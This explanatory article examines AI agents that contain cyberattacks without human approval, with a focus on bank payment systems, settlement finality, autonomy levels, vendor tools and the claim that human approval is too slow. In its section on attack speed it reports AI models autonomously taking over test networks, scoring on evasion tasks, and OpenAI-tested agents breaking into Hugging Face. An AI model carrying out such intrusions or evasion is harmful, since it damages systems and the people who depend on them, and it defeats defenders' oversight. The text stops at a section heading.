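# AI agents that detect and stop cyberattacks without human approval, and their limits in payment systems

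## How security teams respond to attacks and how payment systems settle

Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor their computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Security teams have started to give some of this work to AI agents, which are systems that plan steps, use tools and act towards a goal. They are built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some agents only investigate and report, while others can isolate a machine, disable an account or block network traffic. An organisation can let these agents respond autonomously, meaning that no person has to approve the action first.

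Autonomous response is difficult in payment systems because they carry very large sums on a daily timetable, and nobody can reverse a payment once it has settled. Operators therefore have to worry about both a thief who gets in and a defence that switches off the wrong machine.

### From alert to recovery

An ordinary intrusion at a company outside the payments industry might begin when an employee opens an attachment that starts a new program on her laptop. The program begins to contact an internet address that no machine in the company has contacted before. Monitoring software on the laptop records the program and its connection. The firewall, which controls traffic between the company's network and the outside, also records the connection, and the login server records where her account has been active. These sensors all send their records, called events, to a central store, where detection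 software checks them.

Detection software can look for signatures, the known traces of known attacks, or for behaviour that departs from a baseline of what is normal for a machine or an account. *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) recommends that payment systems use both, and names the SOC as one way to provide the continuous monitoring that regulators expect. It was issued by the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), through which central banks set standards for payment systems, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the securities regulators' body. The strange address matches no signature, but it departs from the baseline, so the software raises an alert.

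An analyst now does triage, deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and whether it should be handled before others. Many alerts are false positives, meaning harmless activity classed as an attack, and this address could easily belong to a new supplier. If it does not, the analyst investigates what the program did, whether the employee's account has since logged in anywhere unusual, and whether other laptops have contacted the same address. Containment then stops the attack from spreading, here by cutting the laptop off from the network and disabling the account. Recovery follows, with a clean laptop, new passwords and a check that nothing of the attacker's remains. Security teams use "mitigation" to cover containing the attack, removing the attacker and restoring service.

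Investigation and containment overlap. CPMI-IOSCO tell operators to investigate an attack thoroughly and, while still investigating, to act immediately to prevent further damage. Operators will therefore usually have incomplete information when they first decide to contain an attack.

Who may take that decision depends mostly on what the action could break. Arrangements differ between firms, but commonly a junior analyst can close an alert or isolate an office laptop on her own judgement. To cut off a server that customers depend on, she would normally need approval from an incident manager, and probably also from the manager responsible for the service, who knows what will stop working. The decision to disconnect the firm from an outside network may go up to senior executives. CPMI-IOSCO ask operators to set decision-making responsibilities and clear escalation procedures in advance, because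 an incident may have to be escalated quickly, but they do not prescribe a particular chain of approval.

### What an agent adds to a playbook

Much of a SOC's routine work follows playbooks, which are responses written in advance for people or software to carry out when stated conditions are met. For example, if a file with a known malicious signature appears on an office laptop, a playbook might require isolating the laptop, opening a case and telling the owner. When software runs this playbook, no person approves the individual isolation, so machines already act on their own in security. But a person decided beforehand what should happen in this type of case, and anyone can read the playbook to learn what the software will do.

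A playbook's author has to foresee the conditions it will handle, and our laptop, with its unknown program and unknown address, fits none of them. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe conventional monitoring as largely passive, since it compares predefined streams of data with fixed thresholds and rules. An agent works in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool, examines the result and plans again, with a memory of what it has already found. When investigating the laptop, it might pull the login records for the employee's account, find a login to a file server ten minutes later, fetch that server's logs and discover a second program there. The basic difference from a playbook is that the agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, rather than following a sequence written beforehand.

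As agents become more independent, their behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit, according to Lazer and colleagues. They report a proposal from Oesch and co-workers to give each agent a single stage of the work, or a narrow part of one, so that it has fewer possible actions to choose from. Security teams can also let an agent investigate freely but limit it to a short list of responses to what it finds. The amount of human approval required can vary.

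### One payment, from release to settlement

Suppose a company tells its bank to pay $20 million to a supplier with an account at another bank. The bank checks the company's balance and the supplier's details, and its staff approve the payment. The bank's software then writes a payment message and passes it to the message-release server, which holds approved messages and sends them to the payment system. This server is the last of the bank's own machines to handle the message. It belongs to what security staff may call the payment core, the systems that authorise, release, clear and settle payments. The office network, where people read email, is separate from the payment core.

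Large payments between banks mostly go through a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, usually run by a central bank, which settles each payment individually and immediately. Examples are Fedwire in the United States, CHAPS in the United Kingdom and Lynx in Canada. The older alternative, netting, lets payments accumulate and settles only the differences at set times. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million over the day and B owes A $90 million, a netting system moves $10 million at the end, while an RTGS system moves the full $190 million, payment by payment. Netting requires less cash, but until settlement each bank risks the other failing. RTGS removes most of that risk but requires banks to have money on hand throughout the day.

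That requirement explains why a message may not leave the bank as soon as it is ready. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) describes the problem, though its experiments concern an AI agent that advises a bank on when to pay, not one that defends the system. A bank obtains funds from the central bank by pledging collateral, and collateral is expensive, so its cash managers like to hold back less urgent payments and fund them with money arriving from other banks. Those banks are doing the same. When funds run short, delays can spread from one bank to the next and, in extreme cases, end in gridlock. A bank that stops sending payments for an hour can therefore disrupt other banks as well as its own customers.

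When the $20 million message does go out, the central bank checks that the sending bank has the funds, debits its account and credits the account of the supplier's bank. Both accounts are at the central bank, so the payment transfers a claim on the central bank, the safest form of money in the system. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Services* describes its transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed".

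"Final" is a legal term here. *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (CPSS-IOSCO, 2012), the international standard for such systems (CPSS was the CPMI's earlier name), defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, or the discharge of an obligation, at a legally defined moment. The operator has to state in its rules when that moment comes, and finality has to hold under the country's law, including its insolvency law. If the sending bank collapses at three o'clock, a payment that became final at two stays with the recipient, and other banks can rely on it in their own dealings. Without finality, one bank's failure might undo a whole afternoon's payments.

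CPSS-IOSCO require each operator to define the point after which a bank may no longer withdraw a payment that has not yet settled. A bank that spots a bad payment in its own queue can decide not to send it. Once the payment is in the RTGS system, the bank may have little or no time to withdraw it, and after settlement it cannot. It can then ask the recipient's bank to return the money in a new payment, or go to court, but the system will not reverse the entry, because settlement is final even for a stolen payment.

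Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. That comes to 886,695 transfers a day, averaging over $5 million each and totaling roughly $4.6 trillion. Even spread over 24 hours, that would be about ten transfers a second. Mueller notes that private alternatives lack the capacity to take over all of Fedwire's transactions.

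### The two-hour standard

Because so much depends on these systems, regulators have set a target for how quickly they should recover. Under Principle 17 of the 2012 standard, which covers operational risk, an operator's continuity plan should be designed so that critical IT systems "can resume operations within two hours following disruptive events". The plan should also allow the operator to complete settlement by the end of the day of the disruption, even in extreme circumstances. CPSS-IOSCO's explanatory note is slightly softer, saying that an operator "should aim to be able to resume" within two hours, though backup systems should ideally take over immediately. Operators must therefore design and test for recovery within two hours, but an outage may still last longer.

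The end-of-day requirement has the clearest financial reason. A bank that expected $500 million today and receives it tomorrow has to find the money overnight, and its creditors may have to do the same. To meet the standard, operators keep a second site far enough from the first that the same flood or power cut should not hit both, and CPSS-IOSCO suggest that they also consider paper procedures for the most urgent payments. Operators must also be able to establish, with certainty and in good time, the status of every transaction at the moment of the disruption, because restarting without that knowledge could mean making a payment twice or not at all.

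An attack makes all this harder than a flood does, because a second site that faithfully copies the first may also copy corrupted data. When the cyber guidance came out in 2016 with the two-hour goal intact, industry sources told the trade publication Central Banking, in *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance*, that a rapid restart after an extreme attack would be difficult and even dangerous. That is a fair objection to treating two hours as a deadline, but it applies less to what CPMI-IOSCO wrote. They call for "safe resumption", tell operators to use judgement so that restarting does not make matters worse, and expect them to plan for missing the target. They allow little flexibility on completing settlement by the end of the day, which they call crucial.

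The standard applies to the operator of the payment system, not directly to the banks that send payments through it. CPSS-IOSCO say only that critical participants, those whose failure would hurt the others, may have to meet some of the same requirements. The Federal Reserve Board's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025) says that American banks must also protect the systems and processes through which they reach Fedwire. They have 36 hours to notify their regulator after determining that a significant incident has occurred, which is too long to affect what they do in the first few minutes.

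The 2012 standard also covers disruptions from both inside and outside an organisation. If a security team takes a critical payment system offline to protect it, the system is as unavailable as if an attacker had taken it offline.

### An unusual login at 2 p.m.

In a hypothetical case, a bank sends its large payments through an RTGS system. At 2 p.m. on a business day, its SOC receives an alert that a service account on the message-release server has just logged in from a machine it has never used before.

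A service account is a login used by software rather than a person, so there is no employee to call. This one can release payments, so whoever controls it can send messages that the RTGS system will accept as the bank's own. The login used the correct credentials. No suspicious payment has gone out so far and no other alarm has sounded, but genuine payments are queued and several hours of the settlement day remain.

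An engineer may have moved the release software to a new machine that morning and forgotten to tell the SOC, or a backup machine may have taken over from a failing one. An intruder may also have stolen the credentials and be about to use them. At two o'clock the alert looks the same in either case, and telling them apart requires checking the record of planned changes, the history of the unfamiliar machine, and what the account does next.

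The bank can disable the account at once, but this also stops genuine payments, and other banks that were counting on them begin to run short of money. Or it can leave the account working until someone with the authority to decide has seen the evidence, but any payment an intruder releases in the meantime may be final before that person can act.

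## What it means for an AI system to respond without human sign-off

The bank in the 2 p.m. case could settle in advance how much of its decision to hand to a system. Human sign-off means that a person approves an action before it happens. How far a system can go without it depends both on who decides on an action and on which actions the system may take at all. One bank might let an agent block any internet address but never touch an account. Another might let its agent disable any account, provided a manager agrees each time. Both banks could call their agents "partly autonomous", although the risks are very different.

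### Who decides

Suppose the action is disabling the service account on the message-release server. The bank could give a system any of five degrees of authority over it:

1. Recommend. The system advises disabling the account and sets out its evidence. A person decides, and disables the account herself.
2. Act after approval. The system prepares the change and makes it once a person agrees.
3. Act unless vetoed. The system announces that it will disable the account in, say, two minutes, and does so if nobody objects.
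4. Act and report. The system disables the account at once and tells the SOC, which can reverse the action.
5. Act within a standing mandate. The system disables accounts whenever its mandate allows. People review the mandate and the overall results every few months, and may never look at this particular case.

Human sign-off remains if the system just recommends actions or waits for approval before acting. A system that acts unless someone vetoes it is responding autonomously. If nobody is at the screen when the two-minute veto window ends, the system disables the account without anyone's approval. A veto therefore protects the bank only when someone on duty understands the warning and has the authority to object.

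An AI agent can evidently do most of an investigation without any authority to contain an attack. Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, has two agents that only make recommendations, according to iTnews' *CBA builds two AI agents to boost cyber defences*. One reads newly published research on an attack, forms a hypothesis about how it might work against the bank, searches the bank's systems and gives its findings to an analyst for review. This takes about 30 minutes, while an analyst used to need a couple of days. The other gathers context for an alert so that analysts can judge whether the activity is malicious. Andrew Pade, who runs the bank's cyber defence operations, said the first agent does up to 70% of the work that analysts used to do, but his team still decides what action to take.

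*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, uses four levels of autonomy, from systems that only recommend to systems that plan and act from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The survey stresses that the levels describe the authority people give a system, not its ability. The same language model could run an assistant that needs approval for every action or an agent that acts without any. The scale has no separate level for a human veto, and it does not distinguish reporting each action from reviewing a mandate every few months. A SOC needs the distinction between reporting and review because it affects how long a mistake can go unnoticed.

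Lazer and colleagues rank systems from 0 to 4 by a mixture of authority and sophistication. They rate the security risk as minimal at the bottom, where systems give fixed responses to fixed inputs, and very high at the top, where systems plan and learn continuously. These ratings are a reasonable guide to how hard a system is to audit, but a system's sophistication doesn't determine its authority. A crude firewall rule would rank near the bottom of the scale even though it can cut off a customer without anyone's approval, and a sophisticated agent can have no authority to act.

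Shahriar and colleagues found that agents built for defence have less autonomy than agents built to simulate attacks, because people often require defensive agents to seek approval.

### What the system may do

Common response actions differ in how easily a security team can reverse them and how much they can break. Both depend heavily on the target.

| Action | How to reverse it | What it can disrupt |
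|---|---|---|
| Block an internet address | Remove the block, usually within seconds | Often nothing, but a supplier or customer may be using the address |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it after checking that it is clean | One person's work if it is a laptop, a whole service if it is a server |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | One employee, or every process that relies on a service account |
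| Revoke credentials (passwords, keys, open sessions) | Issue new ones, since the old ones are gone | People have to log in again, and software may fail until someone installs new keys |
| Change a firewall rule | Restore the old rule, if someone kept it | Anything from one connection to a whole part of the network |
| Patch a program | Return to the old version, which is not always possible | Service during a restart, and other software that depended on the old version |
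| Roll back to an earlier state | Difficult unless someone saved the current state first | Everything recorded since the earlier copy |

Reversing an action does not reverse its effects. Someone at the bank can enable the service account again in seconds, but that does not help a payment that has already missed the end of the settlement day. Restoring an earlier copy of payment records is particularly awkward because it would lack payments that have since become final.

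A team also has to know about an automatic action before it can reverse it. Microsoft's Defender security software can contain attacks automatically, but customers with many incidents found these actions hard to track. Microsoft has since added a list of which actions are still in force and which have expired.

An organisation deciding what to permit can choose actions that restrict an account or machine without shutting it off completely. Microsoft's "disable user" action suspends an account in the organisation's directory, while "contain user" leaves it active there but restricts its use on protected machines, including logins, file access and network connections. When Defender isolates a device, Microsoft lets the customer keep chosen services connected. The organisation could, for example, stop the service account from logging in anywhere except its usual server, which would shut out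 the unfamiliar machine and let genuine payments continue. That would help only if the intruder had not also reached the usual server.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

AI agents are the latest security tools to act without human sign-off, but such tools existed long before language models. Intrusion prevention systems inspect network traffic and drop whatever matches the signature of a known attack. Tools for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) came later and run playbooks across several products. Automatic containment on endpoints (laptops, servers and other devices) added judgements based on many signals at once. Microsoft introduced its version, automatic attack disruption, in 2022, according to Packt's *Microsoft Defender XDR's automatic attack disruption*.

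Vendors tend to call all of this "autonomous" or "AI-driven", but it involves three mechanisms that can fail in different ways.

Playbooks rely on fixed rules. For the 2 p.m. case, the rule might be to disable a service account if it logs in from a machine that is not on its list. This would disable the account whether a thief is using it or an engineer has moved the software to a new machine.

A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely it is that some activity is an attack, and a high enough score triggers an action that people chose beforehand. Its decisions are harder to explain than those of a rule. But because it makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, a team can measure its precision by checking what share of its last thousand alarms concerned real attacks.

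An agent chooses its own steps. It might check the record of planned changes, find nothing, then look up who set up the unfamiliar machine and find that one of the bank's engineers did so that morning. A rule that checks only the login would miss this. The agent might also follow a false lead, or take different steps the next time it gets the same alert. Testers therefore have to examine whole sequences of steps, any of which can go wrong. An agent's good record on last month's alerts is also weaker evidence of how it will handle next month's than a classifier's would be.

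Many tasks do not need an agent. Kieran O'Meara, chief technology officer of Bendigo Bank, another Australian bank, said that about 80% of the ideas his staff pitched for agents were really problems for deterministic software, which always does the same thing with the same input. His estimate, in iTnews' *Bendigo Bank scoping more than 3000 ideas for AI use*, covers the whole bank, not just security, but the point applies to security too. If a known malicious file appears on an office laptop, a playbook will isolate the laptop as well as an agent would, and more predictably.

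### One stolen account, step by step

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a prototype that shows how an agent might handle a stolen account. In the test case, an intruder tricks a finance employee into giving up login details and uses them to enter the employee's workstation. Several alerts follow within minutes, including one about a request for access to the finance database server, which this employee has never used.

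The prototype puts the alert into a standard form and adds what the company already knows: the employee works in finance, the server rates nine out of ten for importance, and the employee has no history of accessing it. GPT-4, the prototype's language model, then proposes explanations. The use of stolen credentials to move through the network has a confidence score of 0.74, abuse of the login system to gain higher privileges has 0.52, and a harmless misconfiguration has 0.21. The scores reflect how well the evidence supports each explanation. They add up to more than one, so they are not probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations.

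Next, the prototype compares each explanation with a map of the network and its permissions. It keeps stolen credentials as a possibility because a path from the workstation to the server exists and the employee's permissions allow it. It rejects the harmless explanation because the map shows no service or scheduled task linked to the employee's account. The check is sensible but relies on complete records. In the 2 p.m. case, the innocent explanation is that an engineer moved the software without telling anyone, and such a check could reject it for that reason. Roy and Singh do say that the map has to stay current.

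The prototype then ranks the possible responses with a formula:

score = (0.7 × containment) − (0.3 × business impact)

Containment estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the action would stop the attack, and business impact estimates how much it would harm normal work. Isolating the workstation rates 0.92 for containment and 0.15 for impact, which gives a score of 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.498 and monitoring it scores 0.105, so the prototype recommends isolation.

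With these weights, the formula would isolate the machine even if the business could not run without it. At an impact of 1.0, isolation would still score 0.344, more than three times the score for monitoring. An organisation can change the weights, but it is a separate rule in the design that protects such a machine, by sending plans with a high projected impact to a human analyst and letting only lower-risk plans go ahead. *Agentic AI Cybersecurity Framework* (Kebande, 2026) similarly leaves complex or high-risk cases to people, though nobody has yet built the design it describes.

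After isolating the workstation, a working agent would continue the loop. Shahriar and colleagues include a reflection stage, in which the agent evaluates its own reasoning before the next round. The agent would then look for the employee's account on other machines. If the account had just logged in from a second machine, disabling it would probably become the better choice.

Roy and Singh ran the prototype only in dry-run mode, on an invented network of 50 nodes, so it never isolated anything. One pass took about half a second, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but it is no evidence that such a system would usually choose correctly.

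### What vendors let their products do

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption acts before it notifies the security operations center (SOC). According to Microsoft, it combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. It can isolate a device, disable or contain a user, and block addresses. The SOC then sees a yellow banner describing what happened and can undo every action. Customers can exempt particular accounts, devices or addresses, but Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken the protection.

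Microsoft's system is mainly a set of classifiers that together choose from a fixed list of responses. Microsoft lists decision trees, neural networks and small language models among its components. Before releasing new detectors widely, the company runs them in what it calls audit mode. This is a form of shadow mode, a trial in which a system records what it would have done without acting.

Microsoft claims a precision of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on data from real use. If that is right, no more than about ten in every thousand containments affect something harmless. However, precision does not count the attacks the software misses, and a figure drawn from many organisations may not hold for a bank's payment machines, which behave differently from most office computers. Microsoft also decides which detections were correct, using its own models' outputs and its experts'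 judgement.

Microsoft gives one detailed example of automatic isolation, at a direct-selling company called QNET. Two detectors raised alarms at 9:23:20 a.m., and the software isolated the machine 128 seconds later without action by anyone at QNET. Choosing a response took 102 of those seconds. The 128 seconds are measured from the first serious alert, though, and Microsoft's main timeline puts the opening of the malicious file earlier, between 8:30 and 9:22. This is also a single success that the vendor chose to publish. Microsoft introduced automatic isolation for workstations only, so it would not have covered the bank's message-release server. But attack disruption can also disable accounts, which is the action being considered in the 2 p.m. case.

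A newer feature, predictive shielding, acts on weaker evidence. Microsoft says that when the software detects credential theft on a device, it can restrict accounts whose credentials the thief has probably seen, before anyone has misused them. This could stop an intruder early, but it also means restricting accounts the intruder may never have controlled. That makes "precision" harder to define, because the attack is real but a restricted account might have been safe.

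Microsoft has given its language-model agents less authority than its classifiers. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog, describes a triage agent that decides whether alerts are real and another agent that carries out long investigations. The post calls them autonomous, but they give their verdicts, findings and reasoning to analysts, who then act on them. It claims the triage agent found 6.5 times as many malicious phishing alerts as human analysts working alone. Without the number of false positives, that figure is not enough to justify letting the agent contain attacks without approval.

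In November 2026 Microsoft announced Perception, a platform of agents that simulate attacks, investigate alerts and help fix weaknesses. Automated playbooks can start when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but security teams must approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. Those are the actions most likely to cause an outage.

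CrowdStrike, another large security company, leaves more of the choice to the customer. Its Charlotte AI includes an agent that classifies new detections and recommends next steps. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025) explains that the classification can also trigger a response workflow, with actions such as isolating a machine. In that case, Charlotte classifies the detection and a workflow set up beforehand acts on it, so the arrangement is somewhere between an agent and a playbook.

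CrowdStrike lets customers define what to automate, when, and under what conditions, which it calls "bounded autonomy." One customer might use Charlotte only for recommendations, while another lets it isolate laptops and report afterwards. CrowdStrike also says that analysts keep control over final decisions. For a customer that has automated isolation, this can only mean that people set the conditions beforehand and can intervene afterwards, without approving each isolation.

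CrowdStrike claims that Charlotte triages detections with over 98% accuracy, a figure that Intelligent CISO's *CrowdStrike announces availability of agentic AI, Charlotte AI Detection Triage* repeats. A footnote to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* defines accuracy as how often Charlotte's decisions match those of CrowdStrike's expert analysts, so a wrong decision counts as accurate if the analysts made the same mistake.

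Agreement can also be high simply because most detections are harmless. If 98 of every 100 were harmless, a system that dismissed all of them would agree with a perfect analyst 98% of the time and miss both attacks. Charlotte is presumably far better than that, but the percentage alone doesn't show it. Nor do these numbers show which of the two products is better, since Microsoft's 99% is for alarms that led to action and CrowdStrike's 98% is for triage decisions of every kind.

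### Bendigo Bank's plan to withdraw people later

Bendigo Bank intends to change its agents' degree of autonomy over time. In June 2026 its chief security officer, Gajan Ananthapavan, said the bank was building what might be Australia's "first agentic SOC" (security operations centre), because attacks now required a response at "machine speed". iTnews' *Bendigo Bank aims to have Australia's "first agentic SOC"* reports that the bank had installed three Google security products within four months and switched off its older systems, in partnership with the consulting firm PwC. Ananthapavan described the agents as an evolution of SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response).

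Ananthapavan said the bank was at a very early stage and would keep humans in the loop while it built confidence in the agents. It would then look for "the right time to pull humans out of the loop" and move staff to more valuable security work. He expected the bank to rely less on junior and mid-level analysts, who do much of the triage.

Requiring approval at first helps the bank learn. It can record whether analysts accept or reject each proposed action, then compare their decisions with what the incident turned out to be. These records are less useful if analysts approve proposals out of habit, because their agreement is then weak evidence that the agent was right.

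A bank will remain answerable for its security even when its AI system responds to attacks without human approval. In August 2026 Australia's banking regulator began court proceedings over a March 2023 cyberattack on Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, citing inadequate controls and gaps in accountability. The bank admitted the breaches and agreed to a penalty of A$8 million, according to *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* (Beaton, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

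Ananthapavan cited the web application firewalls that protect customer-facing services as his example of what agents might eventually change. He did not mention the payment core, give a date for letting agents act without human approval, or name a test they would have to pass first.

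## The argument that human approval is too slow

Advocates of autonomous response, including Bendigo Bank, argue mainly that human approval is too slow. They say attacks now unfold in minutes, faster than people can triage alerts and approve actions, and that most of the loss comes from the delay. They conclude that the defence must act without human approval.

In *Agentic AI may close fintech's cyber defence gap*, Jagtap argues that human approval is too slow to protect India's financial technology firms. India's instant payment network carried an average of 20 billion transactions a month in 2025. Defenders of a system like that have to cover every weakness, because an attacker needs only one, and language models now help unskilled criminals write malware and convincing phishing emails. Jagtap considers a timely response "impossible to carry out using only human capabilities". A single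 agent could combine the skills of several specialists and act as soon as certain conditions are met. Jagtap also warns that a badly governed agent may create as many vulnerabilities as it fixes, and wants firms to set its permissions and test it under simulated attack before deploying it.

Much of this is right. But the evidence for each premise is uneven, and the conclusion claims more than the premises support.

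### How fast attacks move

The most relevant measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to others. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. Two official papers repeat the number: *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The figure still comes from a company that sells products for stopping intrusions quickly.

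The two papers also differ on how much attackers sped up. Crisanto and colleagues write that attackers became 65% faster in a year, which implies a previous average of about 48 minutes. Adrian and colleagues write that the average breakout time fell by 65%, which implies a previous average of about 83 minutes. They add that in extreme cases attackers broke out within seconds.

Other warnings about speed concern the time available to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes a "collapse of defensive time buffers" in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). By custom, a researcher who finds a serious software flaw often gives the vendor up to 90 days to fix it before publishing. Attackers then used to need more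 time to turn the published flaw into a working attack. According to the ESRB, AI models can reportedly compress this whole process into much less than a day, and the gap between the first attack and widespread automated attacks has shrunk from weeks to hours. Crisanto and colleagues say the time from discovery to exploitation has fallen "from weeks to minutes".

These figures come from reports the ESRB cites, not from its own measurements. They describe how long a bank has to install a fix before an attacker gets in. Having hours instead of weeks to do that is a serious problem, but a different one from having minutes to isolate a machine.

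Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person breached nine Mexican government agencies with the help of two commercial AI systems, Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the security firm Gambit Security, report that the attacker could tailor attacks to unfamiliar systems in hours rather than days or weeks. But the whole campaign lasted about seven weeks, and ordinary measures such as patching and changing passwords could have closed many of the security holes.

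### What AI attackers have done on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published independent evidence on what cyberattacks AI can carry out without a human. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

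In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic had withheld from general release, finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

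The conditions favoured the attacker. The models started with access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive tools. They also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access.

AISI also estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, so the trend shows that models are managing harder tasks. Crisanto and colleagues take the trend to mean that defenders will have less time, but it doesn't measure how quickly models carry out an attack.

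In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two Astra models took control even though the network's machines had automated protection. The network had no SOC, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

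The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of a single run. All of these times are far longer than minutes, and a security team that noticed the intruder in the first ten hours of a median run would have had time to discuss a response. However, some of those hours may have gone into research that the team would never see, and the newer model needed little more than a third of the older one's time.

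The test did not include a capable security team, so its results do not show whether a model could evade one. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results provide no evidence that a model could, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in 100% of Irregular's individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the two models scored 52% and 51%. If that pattern holds more widely, AI attackers are getting better at breaking in without getting much better at hiding, so defenders will still have signs of an attack to respond to. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy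 hardened, so the two evaluators apparently use different standards.

AI has also made attacks cheap. *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), estimates that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest. These figures are the price of about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, on each model. They don't establish that the cheapest models could finish the attack. AISI's figure for Zero Energy, a median of $168 per run with GPT-6.2 Astra, is firmer because it comes from attacks that worked. AISI also found that recent open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier.

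The low cost of attacks mainly increases their number. A security operations center that can approve each defensive step against one intruder may be overwhelmed if it has to do the same for fifty at once.

### Where people lose time

Triage and approval take very different amounts of time, and people are slowest at investigation. In July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events, more than any analyst could read in 29 minutes. Crisanto and colleagues report that the analysis took hours rather than days.

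But an agent can do that work without the authority to contain anything, as Commonwealth Bank's agents do. It can then show a person what it found and what it proposes. Approving a clear proposal might take a minute or two, if the right person is there and understands it.

Approval is often slow because nobody with the authority to give it is available. If an alert comes at three in the morning and the only manager who may disconnect the server is asleep, the bank can lose an hour before anyone considers the evidence. Staff on duty around the clock with authority to act would remove most of that delay without giving software new powers. They are expensive, though, and can't help much when damage takes seconds or dozens of alerts arrive together. Still, a bank that has nobody with authority on the night shift should fix that staffing problem before concluding that people are too slow.

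Payments are a harder case because breakout time is the wrong measure. In the 2 p.m. case, the intruder may already control an account on the message-release server and have no need to spread. The intruder would need to send only one payment message, and that payment could be final within seconds. No staffing plan can make human approval that fast. The speed argument is therefore strongest in the payment core, where a mistaken containment can also do the most damage.

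### How much of the loss comes from delay

The premise that delay causes most of the loss has the least evidence. Jagtap gives no figure for it. Adrian and colleagues write that the time available for detection and response has shrunk sharply, but they don't estimate what a minute of delay costs.

The harm from waiting for approval must depend on the attack. A thief copying customer records gets more of them every minute. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for them, may do little visible harm until the encryption starts and then do most of it at once. A bank can still stop a fraudulent payment before it settles, but containing the attack afterwards won't bring the money back. Responding ten minutes sooner could therefore prevent all of the damage or none of it, depending on when the damage occurs.

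Many losses also begin with a much longer delay, in fixing known software flaws. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from Verizon's yearly study of breaches. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13%. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government agency's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote access services.

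Faster containment doesn't fix the weaknesses that let attackers in. If a bank leaves a known flaw open for months, the next intruder can use it even if the bank's agent isolated the last one in two minutes.

Advocates of autonomous response can fairly reply that patching can't always be fast enough. A new patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and the ESRB warns that they may work out how to exploit it before a bank has finished testing the patch and installing it on a critical system. Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Until a fix is in place, a bank depends heavily on containment. It needs both patching and containment to be fast, because each covers a period that the other can't.

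### What speed is an argument for

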